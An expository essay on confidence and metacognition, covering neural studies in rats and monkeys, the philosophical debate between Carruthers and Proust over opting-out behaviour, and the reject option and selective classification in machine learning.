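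Kiani and Shadlen recorded from the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps control eye movements. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, explains why researchers already thought these neurons track the evidence for a choice. While the monkey watches the dots, neurons linked to the target it will choose fire faster and faster, and those linked to the other target fire less than they otherwise would. Firing rises more steeply when more of the dots move together, and the rise stops when the monkey commits to an eye movement.

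Activity like this can indicate confidence as well as choice. If the neurons for the left target are much more active than those for the right, the monkey will look left and is probably correct. If neither group is much more active than the other, the evidence is weak and the certain reward is the better option. Lak and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that neurons representing a perceptual decision also encode confidence in it. A single quantity would then determine both choice and confidence, as distance from the criterion does in signal detection theory.

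A later model supports the idea that a monkey can base its choice and its confidence on the same inference. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, modelled monkeys that judged the direction of motion and could also make a wager. Their model, which infers the probable state of the world from noisy information, explained the monkeys' accuracy and predicted their confidence. It also reproduced known mismatches between the two, such as the *hard-easy effect*, in which confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Poor calibration alone is therefore not a sign that confidence comes from a separate system.

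*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case. It traces apparently irrational confidence to how neurons inhibit each other within the circuits that make the decision.

Two other lines of research found confidence signals outside the parietal cortex. In 2013, Yutaka Komura and his co-workers reported that activity in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain that is closely connected to visual areas, followed monkeys' confidence. When they silenced it, the monkeys opted out more often but classified what they saw just as well. Lak and colleagues object that the monkeys might have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive. This objection is strong, because the monkeys may only have shifted their criterion for opting out. To show that confidence itself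 had suffered, researchers would need evidence that the monkeys had become worse at picking out the trials they would get wrong.

In 2012, Paul Middlebrooks and Marc Sommer published recordings from monkeys doing the task in which they moved their eyes to make a choice and then bet on whether it was right. Activity in the supplementary eye field, a frontal-lobe area involved in eye movements, was related to the bets. The monkeys had to carry information from the choice to the bet, so an area that links the two is a plausible place to look for monitoring. But the researchers did not silence the area, and its activity might only have reflected the reward the monkeys expected.

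### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex in monkeys

Kentaro Miyamoto and his co-workers extended the search to memory. They used brain imaging, in studies from 2017 onwards, to link monkeys' confidence in recognizing objects to activity in the dorsal and anterior prefrontal cortex, towards the top and front of the frontal lobe. Subias and colleagues also cite experiments by Sze Chai Kwok and by Robert Hampton on monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of this region. They interpret these experiments as separating an animal's memory from its judgments about that memory.

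The most detailed evidence comes from *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Yudian Cai, Kwok and others, 2022). Two of the study's four macaques received brain stimulation. These two saw a pair of pictures and had to touch the sharper or the blurrier one, depending on the monkey. They then kept a hand on the chosen picture while waiting for a possible reward. As with the rats, the time they were willing to wait served as the measure of confidence.

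The researchers placed a magnetic coil over area 46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and gave a single pulse on each trial to disrupt the neurons beneath it. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey's choice. For comparison, the monkeys also received sham stimulation.

When the sham pulse came early, each extra second of waiting was associated with a 16% increase in the odds of being correct for one monkey and a 19% increase for the other. With a real pulse at the same moment, this association disappeared in both monkeys. So did the signature of confidence, in which waits rise with the difference between the pictures on correct trials and fall with it on errors. A real pulse after the choice had no such effect. Neither the early nor the late pulse changed the monkeys' accuracy, reaction times or average wait.

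The unchanged accuracy does not by itself show that the pulse left the monkeys' vision intact, because the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty to hold accuracy steady. If the pulse had blurred the monkeys' vision, the procedure would have made the pictures easier to tell apart, and accuracy might have stayed the same. Cai and colleagues therefore also compared the difficulty of the trials and found no significant change in either monkey, although one came fairly close (p = 0.07). Accuracy at a given difficulty did not change either. These checks make a loss of vision unlikely, though with two monkeys a small one could have gone undetected.

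The early pulse also made the monkeys' waits depend on reaction time, with shorter waits after slower choices. In Hampton's terms, they seem to have switched from a private cue to a behavioral one. Cai and colleagues suggest that they were compensating for a loss of introspection. The correlation was weak, at −0.195, so reaction time accounted for only about 4% of the variation in waiting. The monkeys may normally have relied simply on the strength of the evidence for their choice.

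Only the early pulse had an effect, which suggests that area 46d contributes while the monkey is still weighing the pictures. If confidence came from reviewing the finished decision, we would expect the later pulse to have the larger effect. The result fits with confidence forming alongside the choice, even though the researchers could disrupt one without the other.

### One signal or two

The parietal recordings and the disruption experiments are compatible if confidence can be represented in more than one brain area. Lak and colleagues suggest that the areas that make a perceptual decision compute choice and confidence together, then pass confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. Recordings from the decision areas would then show neurons that carry both signals, while silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would affect only how long the animal waits. This is probably the best current explanation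 of both findings.

If confidence is already present in the decision circuit, the orbitofrontal cortex might only receive that signal and use it to set how long the animal waits. Researchers could test this by silencing the orbitofrontal cortex while recording from the decision circuit. If the circuit's activity still predicted errors as well as before, the animal would have lost its use of confidence but not the signal itself. If it predicted errors less well, the orbitofrontal cortex would have to contribute to the signal.

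The species and tasks also differ too much for the results to form a single map of confidence in the brain. The rats judged smells, while the monkeys judged motion, sharpness or memories. The pulses that disrupted the monkeys' confidence came while the animals were deciding, whereas neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex carry confidence while the animal is waiting. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019) implicate two more regions in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*.

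Researchers also disagree about how general these signals are. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a signal that supports metacognition should arise whatever the source of the information and should guide more than one kind of behavior. They report that single orbitofrontal neurons meet this standard. Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their monkeys also did a memory task, judging which of two frames had come first in a video. Monkeys that were more accurate on one task tended to be more accurate on the other, but how well their waits tracked their accuracy on one task did not predict how well they did so on the other. With four monkeys, however, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence for separate systems.

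### What a separate circuit would represent

Lak and colleagues describe the role of the orbitofrontal cortex as "second-order and metacognitive". The role is second-order in that the area probably receives the results of a decision made elsewhere. But a circuit can process another circuit's output without representing it as a mental state. For example, neurons in the visual cortex respond to signals that began in the eye, and nobody concludes from this that they represent the eye as seeing.

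*Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* (Li and Wang, 2021) shows that a separate confidence circuit might be simple. In the model, one group of neurons ramps up its activity as evidence accumulates, and a second group only detects how steep the ramp is. The second group reproduces typical features of confidence in people and animals through adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less to steady input than to changing input. Silencing the second group would presumably remove the model's confidence but leave its choices intact, which is the dissociation that researchers look for.

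The equation for the best waiting time also supports this. The rat needs a value for C, the probability that its choice was correct. Leaving aside the few trials on which the experimenters withheld water, C is also the probability that this port will eventually deliver it. The first description is about the rat's decision and the second is about the port, but both give the same number and therefore the same waiting time. A review, *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex*, favors the second kind of description. It treats confidence as one of several sources, alongside reward learning, from which the orbitofrontal cortex predicts outcomes.

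*Rat Study Reveals Orbitofrontal Cortex Cells That Power Learning Under Uncertainty* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025) reports that a UCLA team found neurons in rats that are most active when the outcome of a decision is uncertain. An outcome can be uncertain because the animal doubts its own answer or because the world is unpredictable, as when a lever gives a reward half the time. Researchers would have to separate these two kinds of uncertainty to show that such neurons monitor the animal's own decisions.

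A signal's generality also doesn't show whether it represents confidence or an estimate of the chance of reward. A signal that works for both smells and sounds, and guides both waiting and later choices, is more abstract than a habit attached to one odor. But an estimate of the chance of reward would be equally general, because all these tasks involve reward.

Subias and colleagues conclude more modestly that the prefrontal experiments support metacognition only in the procedural sense. They cite the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey with a disrupted prefrontal cortex can have the information it needs to answer correctly but behave as if it doesn't.

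## Carruthers's first-order explanation and the replies to it

A rat that waits for water needs to estimate whether the port will deliver it, and it can do so without thinking about its own decision. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended explanations of this kind since 2003, when he proposed his "third alternative" in reply to Smith and his co-workers. He has since changed his explanation of what happens when an animal declines.

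### Two trials, four versions

In one trial, Natua the dolphin hears a tone of 2,085 Hz, near his threshold, and can press High, Low or the middle paddle. In a different experiment, one of Hampton's monkeys sees a picture and, some time later, must choose whether to take the memory test.

The 2003 version mainly concerns what the animals think about. On this account, Natua thinks about the tone and the paddles, and the monkey thinks about the picture and the food. Neither is acting out of habit or thinking about its own state of mind.

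In 2008 Carruthers added that beliefs and desires come in degrees. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, reconstructs this version for the density task, and the same steps work for Natua. He weakly believes that the tone is the high one, and about as weakly that it is a lower one. He strongly wants to get food and to avoid a time-out. This gives him a weak desire to press High and an equally weak desire not to, so he holds back.

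Suppose Natua values food at 1, a time-out at −1, and the middle paddle at 0.5 because its food comes later. If he believes to degree 0.55 that the tone is low, pressing Low is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and pressing High is worth −0.1, so he presses the middle paddle. If he believes it to degree 0.9, pressing Low is worth 0.8, so he presses Low. To choose this way, he only has to think about tones, paddles and food.

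Carruthers also proposed a gatekeeping mechanism, and *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) quotes his description of it. When two plans are too close in strength, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on whichever is ahead at that moment, and the animal looks for more information instead. This could explain why Natua wavered near his threshold.

The gatekeeper plays a smaller role in the memory trial, because the monkey has not yet seen the pictures and so can't be torn between them. The monkey's choice depends on how strongly it expects to pass the test. In later papers, Carruthers explains how a memory could affect that expectation without the monkey thinking about the memory.

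In 2012 Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie gave feelings the main role in this explanation. As Carruthers later summarized it, an animal rehearses each available action in working memory and responds emotionally to the likely result. Natua imagines pressing High, expects it to fail, and feels bad about pressing it. Imagining Low feels just as bad, and imagining the middle paddle feels better. The bad feeling is about pressing a paddle, as fear of a dog is about the dog.

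For the memory trial, Carruthers proposes the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplies X. If an image of a rooster comes to mind, the monkey takes the test. If nothing comes to mind, it declines. A person might describe the same strategy as "If I could recall the picture, I took the test", which refers to recall, whereas Carruthers's rule refers only to what was on the screen.

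Carruthers and Williams treat the feeling as a response to risk. Both answers look like bad bets to Natua. The monkey judges its chances to be good if the picture is still in its working memory and poor if it is not. They argue that the monkey needs to have a memory but does not need to monitor it. In their view, having a memory just consists in being disposed to act differently with it than without it.

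A partly faded memory complicates Carruthers's first-order explanation. Carruthers says the monkey should take the test if its image is vivid enough. Vividness is a property of the image, not of the picture the monkey saw, since a bright picture can leave a faint memory. The monkey must therefore respond to a property of its own representation. This doesn't show that the monkey represents that property, since a pupil shrinks in bright light without representing the brightness. Much of the dispute is about whether an animal can respond to such a property without representing it.

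### The argument in steps

The argument that Carruthers and Williams make about opting out can be set out as follows:

1. In the sense used in research on people, a metacognitive process is about another mental process and does not merely control it.
2. Animals such as monkeys have beliefs and desires of different strengths, foresee the results of their actions, and have feelings about those results.
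3. These abilities are enough to make an animal decline trials it would probably get wrong.
4. If a simpler explanation accounts for a behavior, that behavior is not evidence for a more elaborate one.
5. People who say they declined because they felt unsure are interpreting their own behavior. Their reports do not show that awareness of uncertainty made them decline.

On Carruthers's account, opt-out tests give no reason to credit animals with metacognition in this sense. Animals might still have it, and Carruthers and Williams allow that monkeys could be aware of remembering or forgetting.

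Smith also appeals to simplicity, arguing that people and monkeys should get the same explanation. This does not count against the fourth step, because Carruthers and Williams explain both without metacognition. The argument favors neither side until someone has shown whether people use metacognition in these tasks.

Carruthers and Williams also have an evolutionary reason for doubt. People depend heavily on learning from each other, so if our ancestors could already monitor their own thinking, natural selection should have made us very good at it. But people judge their own knowledge rather poorly. The skill develops late in childhood, varies between cultures and seems to depend partly on teaching, while infants already show some understanding of other minds. Carruthers and Williams conclude that we learn about our own minds by turning this ability to understand others, known as mindreading,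 on ourselves.

One might object that exact arithmetic also develops late and needs teaching, yet animals clearly have a rough sense of number. They reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, too recent for selection to have had much effect, whereas people have always learned from others. This is a fair answer, but the evolutionary argument also relies mostly on judgments that people make explicitly, which might be poor even if a simpler form of monitoring were ancient and reliable.

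### What people's reports show

Smith and his co-workers rely heavily on the resemblance between people and animals. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* describes some of the results as among the strongest similarities in performance between humans and other species. If people decline trials in a certain pattern because they know they are unsure, it is natural to think that monkeys showing the same pattern also know they are unsure.

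Carruthers and Williams accept that people decline because they are uncertain, but say this is different from declining because they are *aware* of being uncertain. Someone asked afterwards why she declined can infer that she was unsure, even if she never had that thought during the trial. If she did have it, it might not have affected her choice. They cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused them to act.

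This weakens the reports as evidence, but it doesn't show that awareness has no effect on the choice. In 2014 Carruthers proposed testing this with people who have difficulty representing mental states, including many people with autism. If opting out doesn't require such representations, these people should still opt out on the right trials, but their explicit judgments of their own uncertainty should be less accurate.

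Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested this in 2019 with autistic adults and a matched comparison group. Both groups did an opt-out task modelled on the animal tests. They also did a task with similar materials in which they reported their confidence. The autistic adults opted out as well as the comparison group but were worse at judging their confidence. Scores on mindreading tests were related to confidence judgments but not to opting out. Performance on the two tasks had a correlation close to zero in both groups.

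The result supports the prediction and makes it hard to treat opting out as an early form of the ability behind people's confidence reports. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence by itself, because two unreliable measures of the same ability can also correlate poorly. Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, but see little reason to think there are.

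The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks there are two. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes a similar split in young children. In one experiment, three-year-olds declined the right trials in a visual task, but how well they did so was unrelated to whether they understood that other people can have false beliefs. In another, children aged three and a half learned which animal went with which object, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. When they had remembered a pair correctly, they rated their confidence no higher, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces.

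Carruthers can take these results to mean that declining doesn't require metacognition, and Proust can take them to mean that some metacognition doesn't require an understanding of minds. Both expect the same difference between what people do and what they report, so more examples of this difference will not settle their disagreement.

*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* (2025) more directly challenges the first-order account as applied to people. It argues that people's feelings of certainty can differ even when their probability estimates are the same. For example, someone might give a coin toss and a half-forgotten name the same 50% chance, yet feel that she ought to know the name. If this is right, estimates of risk do not fully explain human feelings of uncertainty. But the argument concerns people who reflect on themselves, and a monkey's choices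 may involve only estimates of risk.

### Whether the gatekeeper is already metacognitive

Couchman and colleagues argue that Carruthers reintroduced metacognition with his gatekeeper, because it meets the definition of a second-order process. The gatekeeper assesses whether the outputs of first-order thinking are likely to produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy if they are not.

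Comstock replies that the gatekeeper only compares the strengths of beliefs. He likens it to the metal strips in a thermostat, which expand as a room warms and change the reading on the display. A person can learn the temperature from the display, but the thermostat doesn't become aware of anything. Carruthers and Williams make a similar point about the brain system that checks unattended sights and memories for relevance. The system monitors their content but does not represent them as perceptions or memories.

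Comstock is right about the mechanism as Carruthers described it. Comparing two plans doesn't require representing either one as a plan, just as a pair of scales doesn't need to represent weight. Couchman and colleagues also describe a more sophisticated mechanism than the one in the passage they quote, which mentions how strong the plans are but not how likely they are to be correct. Their objection would be stronger against a gatekeeper that adjusted itself, for example by making the animal more cautious whenever close decisions had turned out badly. That gatekeeper would be tracking how reliable the animal's judgments were, so it would be less obvious that it represented nothing about them.

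They also object that Carruthers relied on the field's oldest experiments and neglected those with deferred feedback. But the deferred-feedback experiments are mainly evidence against learned habits, and an animal that foresees a time-out does not need a learned habit. They also cite the failures of capuchins and pigeons. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. The 2016 experiment with six choices supported this explanation, which is more credible because they proposed it before the result.

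Couchman and colleagues also reject the idea that animals understood other minds before they understood their own. They ask how the first mindreader could have attributed wanting to another animal if it had no idea what wanting was. Carruthers and Williams suggest that infants' mindreading relies on a few basic concepts, such as thinking, wanting and seeing. If evolution supplied those concepts, the first mindreader would not have needed to learn them from its own mental states. Opt-out tests can't settle this part of the dispute, which concerns where metacognition came from.

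### Looking before choosing

Animals that look for missing information are a harder case for Carruthers, because they seem to know that they are ignorant. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised the best-known test, which Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) describe in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes behind a barrier. The animal can bend down and look inside the tubes before it chooses one. Children, great apes and some monkeys look more often when they have not seen where the food went. In another study, free-ranging rhesus monkeys also tended to look when they did not know where the food was. Each monkey had only one trial, so it could not have learned to look during the test.

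Carruthers and Williams think curiosity is an emotion-like state whose content is a question about the world, such as "where the food is". An animal becomes curious when it lacks information it needs. Curiosity then prompts it to approach and look, and normally fades once it has an answer. Its curiosity is about the food, so it does not need to think about knowledge or ignorance. People would say that they looked because they did not know where the food was and wanted to know, but Carruthers and Williams think this everyday explanation is wrong for people as well as animals.

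Carruthers and Williams support this with evidence that curiosity is widespread. Pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to learn a few seconds earlier whether any reward is coming, even though the information can't change the outcome. Ten-month-old infants bang an object on a surface after seeing it apparently pass through a wall, and drop it after seeing it apparently float. They add that nobody credits infants of that age with metacognition. But researchers had already reported implicit metacognition in twelve-month-olds, so this claim is now closer to the point in dispute than to common ground.

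Call's experiments with apes rule out some simpler explanations. The apes didn't just search until they saw food. On 17 to 34% of trials, depending on the species, they saw that one tube was empty and then chose the correct one without looking further. They also looked more when looking was easy and the food was valuable. If looking merely competed with the urge to grab the food, an ape that knew where the food was should look less when the food was better.

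Apes occasionally looked even when they had watched the experimenter hide the food. Call compares this to checking several times for one's passport before a trip, because checking is easy and forgetting it would have serious consequences. Degrees of belief can also explain this behavior, since the ape need only weigh the chance that the tube is empty, without doubting its own memory. Suppose an ape believes to degree 0.95 that the food is in the left tube, and the effort of looking has a disutility of 0.3. For food worth 10, looking avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it is worthwhile. For food worth 2, the expected loss is only 0.1, so the ape should choose without looking.

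Carruthers and Williams attribute the failures of other species to differences in cognitive style. Capuchins tend to try everything quickly, while macaques are more cautious. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any failure unless researchers measure cognitive style separately. Researchers tested the earlier suggestion about capuchins and risk, and the explanation of their searching needs a test too.

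### Feelings without concepts

Proust accepts much of this account but thinks it leaves out something that should count as metacognition. In her version of procedural metacognition, an animal monitors and controls its own thinking through feelings, without needing a concept of a mental state.

The feelings come from how easily the mind is working. When Hampton's monkey tries to remember a picture, an image may come quickly, or it may come slowly, along with several competing images. The brain compares this ease, which psychologists call fluency, with what it has learned to expect in similar tasks. The comparison produces a feeling that the task will go well or badly, and the monkey takes or declines the test accordingly. For Natua, a tone that was slow to classify would produce a feeling of uncertainty. Neither animal has to think "I don't remember" or "I can't tell". *The Representational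 Structure of Feelings* gives everyday examples of these feelings, such as finding a task difficult or feeling afterwards that one's answer was right.

On Proust's view, an animal learns from two kinds of feedback. It learns what an answer is worth from food and time-outs, and it learns which internal signs, such as speed, have gone with success. It must then combine its expected accuracy with the possible gains and losses to decide whether to answer. Carruthers's explanation requires the same combination, but he denies that the feeling of uncertainty monitors the animal's thinking. He and Ritchie asked whether an uncertain animal feels bad about possibly being wrong or about possibly missing a reward.

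Proust cites an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for correct answers in the density task and lost all of them after an error. Before classifying a box, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but this led to a time-out, and it still had to classify the box afterwards. Monkeys cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. Since the difficult box stayed on the screen, they were not just escaping an unpleasant stimulus.

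A first-order explanation works here as well. Let n be the number of tokens the monkey holds, p its chance of being right, and k the cost of the time-out, measured in tokens. If it answers without cashing in, it expects to lose (1 − p)n of the tokens it already has. It should therefore cash in when

(1 − p)n > k.

With ten tokens and a time-out worth one, a monkey should cash in whenever p is below 0.9, but with two tokens only when p is below 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that monkeys weigh risk against reward, but both Proust and Carruthers expect them to.

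She also cites an experiment with infants to argue that memory strength alone can't explain such behavior. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider let infants aged 12 and 18 months watch someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, the infants pointed to a box and then searched it, though a hidden pocket kept the toy out of reach. How long they searched depended on both the delay and whether they had pointed to the correct box. Proust says that if memory strength alone were responsible, search time would vary only with the delay. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and an infant with a stronger memory will both point correctly more often and search for longer. The experiment therefore shows that persistence is related to accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a first-order memory as the source of that persistence.

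Carruthers's main answer to Proust is that her definition of metacognition is too broad. The brain constantly predicts and corrects its own activity when it moves a limb or combines sight with sound, and if this counted as metacognition, the term would no longer be useful. Proust replies that those processes run automatically, whereas metacognitive feelings are conscious and the animal can use or ignore them. These feelings also serve goals such as remembering or learning. Her reply narrows the definition but makes it depend on animals having conscious feelings that they can choose to ignore, and opting out alone doesn't show that they have such feelings.

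### A simple representation of a representation

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a different intermediate position in a 2014 paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-representational*. He argues that whenever brains learn from rewards, they may represent their own representations in a very simple way that requires no concept of a mind.

The learning rule used earlier corrects a stored value by a fraction of R − V, the gap between the reward and what the animal expected. Some dopamine neurons signal a gap of this kind, called the *reward prediction error*. Suppose an animal expected 0.5 and got 1, and another time expected 0 and got 0.5. The error is 0.5 both times, although the rewards were different, so the signal can't be about the size of the reward alone. Shea thinks the signal is also partly about the stored value, and indicates that this value was too low and by how much,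 so that the animal can correct it.

A defender of the first-order view could say that the signal means only that the world turned out 0.5 better than usual. That description also fits both cases if the stored value represents what is usual. Philosophers with different theories of representation will then disagree about whether a signal that functions to correct another representation is about that representation.

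Even if Shea is right, the result has limited bearing on opting out. Natua has to decide before the outcome, and a prediction error arrives after it. Prediction errors are also common in animals that learn from rewards, so they can't by themselves explain why only some species opt out. To support metacognition in Natua's trial, a researcher would have to find a similar signal about the reliability of Natua's current judgment. Proust describes a signal that could link prediction errors to such judgments of reliability. It represents the difference between the animal's present confidence and the confidence it has learned to expect from past outcomes.

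### Which disagreements are about words

Hampton defines metacognition by what it does. In Proust's list of Hampton's conditions, an animal needs a main task on which its accuracy varies, and a second behavior that regulates its performance on that task and improves the results. The experimenter must also rule out the three public mechanisms on Hampton's list. A monkey that declines because its memory image is too faint could meet all these conditions. Carruthers can accept all of this and still deny that the monkey is metacognitive, because he requires it to represent its memory as well as use it.

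This part of the dispute is about how to use the word "metacognition." Carruthers recognized this in 2014, when he urged Smith and his co-workers to drop the word and speak only of executive and metarepresentational processes. In those terms, he and Smith agree that the monkeys' choices are executive. Proust agrees with Carruthers that the animals' feelings do not metarepresent anything, but they still disagree about whether the feelings monitor how well the animal's thinking is going, which is at least partly a factual question.

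In 2022 Carruthers and Williams moved closer to their critics. They argued that curiosity, and the signals that a failed memory search produces, involve a representation with the content "unknown". They now count this as a kind of metacognition that needs no model of the mind. Hampton's monkey could have such a representation if it searches its memory for a picture and finds nothing. Carruthers and Williams still maintain that opt-out tests provide no evidence that animals have even a simple model of their own minds.

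Some factual questions can still be tested by experiment. Carruthers and Williams suggest having people look for information while doing a second task. One group would judge their own confidence, and the other would do an equally difficult task that did not involve judging themselves. If looking for information relies on metarepresentation, judging confidence should disrupt the search more than the other task does. Carruthers and Williams predict no difference. A difference would be a serious problem for their account, but the absence of one would not refute Proust, who also thinks such behavior can work without explicit judgments.

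An experiment on fluency could separate her view from theirs more clearly. Researchers could give animals long training, with full feedback, in which trials that feel easy yield no more food than trials that feel hard. An animal that relies on first-order estimates of risk should eventually treat the two kinds of trial the same. If fluency produces a feeling that the animal can't easily unlearn, the animal should keep declining the trials that feel hard, even when this gets it less food.

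## The reject option and selective classification in machine learning

Psychologists have to infer what happens between the tone Natua hears and the paddle he presses. Engineers can choose the signal and threshold a machine uses to decline, so they began by asking which rule for declining leads to the fewest errors. C. K. Chow worked on this in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and noisy equipment could make ambiguous. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the lowest error rate a machine could achieve while rejecting a given share of characters. Engineers still call declining the *reject option*.

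### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is the earlier payoff rule with losses in place of rewards. If the loss is 1 for an error, t for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, the machine should reject a case when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − t. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the rule to a second paper by Chow, from 1970.

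No other rule that rejects the same share of cases makes fewer errors on average than Chow's rule. If another rule rejects the same share but chooses different cases, it must answer some cases that Chow's rule rejects and reject equally many that Chow's rule answers. Every case it adds has an error probability above t, and every case it drops has one of t or less, so the exchange can't reduce the expected number of errors. The other rule can't reduce errors on the cases both rules answer either, because Chow's rule already picks the most probable class.

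The rule also links the error rate to the rejection rate. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89, the machine starts answering cases that have a 10 to 11% chance of error. If these make up 2% of all cases, the machine gets about another 0.2% of all cases wrong. By adding up such steps, the engineer could calculate the error rate from unlabelled data if the machine's probabilities were right.

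In practice the probabilities are estimates. If they are all too high but still rank the cases correctly, the engineer only needs to move the threshold, but moving it can't correct a wrong ranking. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a digit reader gives a probability of 0.95 to "3" on images where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.90 to "7" on images where it is right 90% of the time. A single threshold of 0.92 accepts the unreliable 3s and rejects the reliable 7s. Thresholds of 0.97 for "3" and 0.88 for "7" would correct this, though they wouldn't correct a wrong ranking among the 3s.

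### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule needs a penalty for rejection, which can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. It may be easier to set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

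*Coverage* is the share of cases the machine answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. The table ranks ten predictions by confidence and shows both quantities as the threshold moves down the list.

| Confidence of the last case answered | Is that case correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
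| 0.90 | No | 40% | 25% |
| 0.86 | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.72 | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.65 | No | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.51 | No | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns gives a *risk-coverage curve*. Here a user who can tolerate 15% errors gets 70% coverage. The curve doesn't rise steadily, because one error at 0.90 confidence raises the risk at every level of coverage from there on.

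Averaging the last column gives the area under the curve, 0.153. With the same ten answers, a perfect ranking would put all seven correct ones first and reduce the area to 0.065. The difference of 0.088 measures how badly the confidence scores order the answers, separately from how many answers are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective classification gap as the distance between the real and ideal curves at each level of coverage.

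### Answering only where the surviving rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a machine can guarantee when it has to learn from examples and doesn't know the probabilities. They define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, assigns a class to each case x, and the second, g, gives the probability of answering. With ℓ for the loss on a case (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer) and E for the average over all cases,

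coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ × g(x)] / E[g(x)].

They then imagine a game in which the learner commits to a learning method, and an adversary who knows the method chooses where the examples come from and which rule labels them. A guarantee must hold with high probability whatever the adversary chooses.

In the noise-free case, one of the learner's candidate rules labels every example correctly. The learner can keep every rule that fits its training examples and answer only when they all agree. Since the correct rule is among them, the learner never makes an error. Suppose a machine must label bars "long" if they reach an unknown cut-off in whole centimeters, and training has shown that a 37 cm bar is short and a 42 cm bar is long. The cut-off could be anywhere from 38 to 42 cm, so the machine rejects bars of 38 to 41 cm and answers for all others. If bars come in whole-centimeter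 lengths from 1 to 100, all equally common, the machine has 96% coverage and makes no errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no error-free strategy can cover more cases than this one. When the number of possible rules is finite, the share of cases it rejects shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, there may be no useful guarantee. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or plane, an adversary can choose examples that force an error-free learner to reject everything. On more favorable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, these classifiers can cover most cases.

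The learner in this setting declines because it has not seen enough examples to know which rule is right, whereas Chow's machine knows the probabilities and declines because the character itself is ambiguous. The learner's best strategy therefore doesn't use a threshold on a probability. Real classifiers face both ambiguous inputs and too few examples. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to cases where no available rule is perfect. By abstaining in some region, a learner can match the best available rule on the cases it answers. The exact strategy is too hard to compute, so they approximated it.

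### A guaranteed error rate for a deep network

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method works with a deep network that someone has already trained. The user chooses a maximum error rate, r, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The method also needs labelled examples that the network has not seen in training, and a confidence score for each. The score can be the network's largest softmax probability, which they call the softmax response. The method then works as follows:

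1. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the n examples that this threshold accepts and the k errors among them.
3. It calculates an upper bound, b, on the true error rate. This is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would be so unlikely that the probability is only δ divided by the number of thresholds it will try.
4. If b is below r, it tries a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

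The bound in the third step is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / s

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and s is the number of thresholds. The search halves the range each time, so 5,000 examples need only 13 thresholds. Dividing δ by 13 allows for the chance that one of the 13 looks good by luck.

The bound on the error rate depends heavily on the number of accepted cases. With δ = 0.001 and 13 thresholds, the bound is about 9% if the model makes no errors on 100 accepted cases, and just under 0.95% if it makes none on 1,000.

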